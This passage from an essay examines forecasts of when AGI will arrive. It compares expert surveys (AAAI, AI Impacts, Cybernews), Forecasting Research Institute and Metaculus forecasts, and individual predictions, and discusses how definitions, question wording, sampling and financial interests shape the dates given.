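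The rule uses no information about the problem, and it assumes that one idea is enough. If AGI needed two independent ideas on the scale of the transformer, and researchers looked for both at once, the chance of having both within three years would be about 6%. The chance would be lower if researchers had to find the first before they could look for the second.

Alexander expects faster progress than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and the computers for testing a new idea at full scale already exist. Benson-Tilsen answers a similar argument in his post. Most newcomers work on scaling or varying known methods, he writes, and extra people hardly speed things up when each insight depends on the one before. Alexander thinks companies would turn to the alternatives they have been ignoring if scaling stopped working. For now the returns from scaling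 give them little reason to, so the current rate of new ideas may be a poor guide to how fast the field could find them if it had to.

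## What surveys and forecasters say

In early 2025 most AI researchers doubted that larger versions of existing systems would lead to AGI. The best-known evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). Voss (2026) was still citing the figure that October in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

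The survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered questions about reasoning, 36% about *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% about robots and other AI systems with bodies. If the AGI theme drew a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

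### What "current approaches" meant

AAAI's panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Reasoning models were then only a few months old, and many respondents probably took the current approach to mean training a bigger language model on more text. TechSpot also read the result as a judgement on adding computing power and data to existing models. AAAI interpreted it more broadly, as doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" were sufficient.

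Someone who expected AGI to come from language models with much more reinforcement learning, better memory and better tools could reasonably have answered "unlikely", because those changes go beyond scaling. The laboratories have since done much more than scale, so their progress doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, and the 76%'s answer is weak evidence that the methods of late 2026 will fail.

In the same survey, about 45% of those who answered the questions on reasoning agreed that it "involves a search process". Only 35% of those who answered the questions on AI with bodies thought artificial evolution was a promising route to it, and 7% agreed strongly. Nearly 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. Later results don't settle how large the symbolic share must be, because reasoning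 models work in ordinary language, but AlphaEvolve also relies on conventional software.

The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question in a newer survey, run from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be.

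The 76% and 52% figures come from different questions and different samples, so the fall between them does not measure a change in opinion. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The same respondents also said when they expected AGI, which Cybernews defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. In total, 66% think AGI is here or at most five years away, so at least 18% must think this and also think AGI needs a breakthrough.

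### Dates and what they refer to

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

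Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest AI Impacts survey, carried out in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. They put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

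The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, surveys a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

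FRI asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. News reports often leave out the condition. Without it, the chance by 2050 is roughly 80% × 50% = 40%. The experts' conditional figures for 2039 and 2065 were 25% and 75%, which become 20% and 60%, so the unconditional chance passes 50% in about 2057. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

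Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two AGI questions with very different requirements. The easier one is about "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
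| Metaculus users | July 2026 | one system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
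| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Individual forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of reaching that level. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give dates a decade apart if one is predicting AI's abilities and the other its economic effects.

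In December 2025, Demis Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May 2026 he thought it possible within five years. By October he was talking about 2028 or 2029. These dates are for a demanding definition of AGI, which requires every human cognitive ability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, seems to have moved the other way. Voss reports that in January 2026 he changed his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both dates need careful interpretation. *AI 2027* described the year its authors considered most likely, which is usually earlier than the median when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also makes separate forecasts for several milestones, from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence,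 which would far surpass people at everything. Journalists have called more than one of these milestones "AGI". They can be years apart, so a later date for superintelligence doesn't show that a forecaster now expects automated coding later.

### Asking how far the field has come

The economist Robin Hanson informally asked a small number of experienced AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. He asked about the past because they had seen it firsthand, unlike the future. A typical answer was 5 to 10%. He published his first results in 2012.

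If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/f years. That is 200 years for 10% and 400 for 5%. Since 20 of those years have already passed, 180 to 380 remain.

The result depends on the constant pace much more than on the experts' percentages. Suppose the pace starts growing at a rate g per year. A distance that would take R years at the original pace then takes

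ln(1 + gR)/g years.

With growth of 3% a year, the 180 and 380 years shrink to about 62 and 84. With 10%, they shrink to 29 and 37. Counting from 2012, 10% growth gives dates of 2041 and 2049, close to the medians in the AI Impacts and FRI surveys. The 10% rate is only an illustration, so this agreement is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that Hanson's low percentages are compatible with much earlier dates than his method produced.

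Hanson had some reason to assume a constant pace, because most of the people he asked had noticed no acceleration. But in the 2016 survey in Grace's series, which asked a larger group, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said the first half. Their median career length was six years, so most of them were comparing two short periods when deep learning was spreading through the field. Their answers show that the pace was changing, but not how long it would keep rising.

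Another weakness of the method is that human-level ability in computer vision or translation isn't general intelligence, and a system that needs every ability can't be built until the slowest subfield reaches that level. Nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to human-level ability either. An expert who says "10%" may mean a tenth of the work, the ideas or the score on some test, and these can grow at very different rates.

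Greg Brockman made an estimate of the same type in 2026. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. He didn't say what he was measuring from, so the percentage means little. At a constant pace, AGI would be about three to four and a half years away if the count starts with OpenAI's founding in late 2015, but 17 to 30 years away if it starts with the field's founding conference in 1956.

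### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some early forecasts were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

The public has also expected AGI sooner than experts. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which Americans gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2026. People with degrees in computing or engineering gave somewhat later dates. GovAI compares this with a survey by Toby Walsh, in which the median expert chose 2061 and the median newspaper reader 2039. Machines still can't do nearly all human work, so 2026 looks too early. But it will have been closer than 2061 if they can by the middle of 2043, and researchers now give a date just before that, 2042.

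On narrower questions, experts have predicted some advances too early and others too late. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, and expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. No robot had matched the shop employee by 2022, and the Putnam date was more than twenty years too late. Experts made these errors even though Moravec had described the pattern in 1988, when he observed that physical skills are harder for machines than reasoning.

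Recent forecasts of AI progress in mathematics and software have mostly been too slow. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This was not the only such surprise. A single one would prove little, since anyone who gives a 2% chance to each of a hundred separate events should expect about two of them to happen.

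In spring 2026, FRI asked its panel to predict how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This gain, made in under three weeks, was more than four-fifths of what the median expert had expected in eight months.

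The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours at this reliability by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take about nine months at the pace of METR's whole series since 2019, one doubling every 196 days. The experts' date would be right only if progress slowed sharply. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which is closer to the trend but still later than it implies.

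In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about an earlier round of questions. It wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

It is harder to say whether the same people also expect AGI too late. Test scores can rise without equal progress on unfamiliar or unscored work, so a forecaster could expect scores to rise too slowly and still be right about AGI. Opinions about AI's overall importance have moved less. FRI asked 264 panellists in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. About three-quarters gave a second answer within one level of their first, and the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

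AGI forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be roughly compared with those from 2026. In 2022, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters put it at 20.5%, and a group of 12 to 15 experts put it at 45.5%. The superforecasters' 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047, roughly double their earlier estimate. The experts' 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2050, slightly lower than before, but the newer definition is stricter and the earlier expert group was very small.

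80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to give an earlier date next year, they should give it now. The move from 2059 to 2047 to 2042 in successive AI Impacts surveys therefore suggests that researchers were reacting too slowly to the evidence, although progress may instead have surprised them twice in a row.

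### What the wording does

AI Impacts asks some of its participants about tasks and others about occupations. An occupation counts as fully automated when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in the latest survey, the median date for all occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for all tasks. The gap was even wider in 2023, when the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure why. Perhaps people asked about occupations think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, and can easily imagine one that won't be automated. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the change of wording shifted the median by more than the whole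 series had moved since 2016.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the participants name the year by which AI will have a given chance of success, such as 50%, and the others give the chance of success by a given year. The second version has tended to produce later dates, though both would produce the same curve if people had a definite forecast in mind. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so its single date is a compromise between the two sets of answers.

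When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched its panel in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match. It then reported the answers as if they were the chances of each scenario. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "moderate" and 40% "rapid". That forecaster should answer 40% for "rapid", despite seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the mistake, and FRI corrected its report. Another complaint was that even the slowest scenario described very capable AI, so anyone who expected less had no suitable choice.

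People also change what they mean by AGI without rewriting its definition. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. When a survey leaves AGI undefined, such changes in meaning will appear as changes in the forecast.

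### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

A survey of people who publish about AI leaves out many who know the newest systems best. The AI Impacts team thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. The team checked its 2023 survey for response bias and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but that check doesn't account for people who were never invited. Surveys may also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

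Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. The company researchers may have been better informed, since they use models before release. But they may also have joined those companies because they already believed AGI was near, and many own shares that would be worth much more if it were.

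Senior executives have the clearest financial interest. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both claim that the "singularity", a period of runaway technological change, has already begun. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune (2025) that companies had made big investments "and they have to pay off". He thought even the companies' warnings about danger helped attract attention.

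Sceptics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. LeCun and Sutton have founded companies that will be worth more if language models prove insufficient. University researchers can't afford the largest training runs, so their work matters more if AGI depends on new ideas. Superforecasters have less at stake. Their median for AGI is only three years earlier than the experts', so commercial interest can't be the main reason for FRI's late dates. It could explain more of the difference between those dates and company leaders' dates, but so could the leaders' knowledge of unreleased models.
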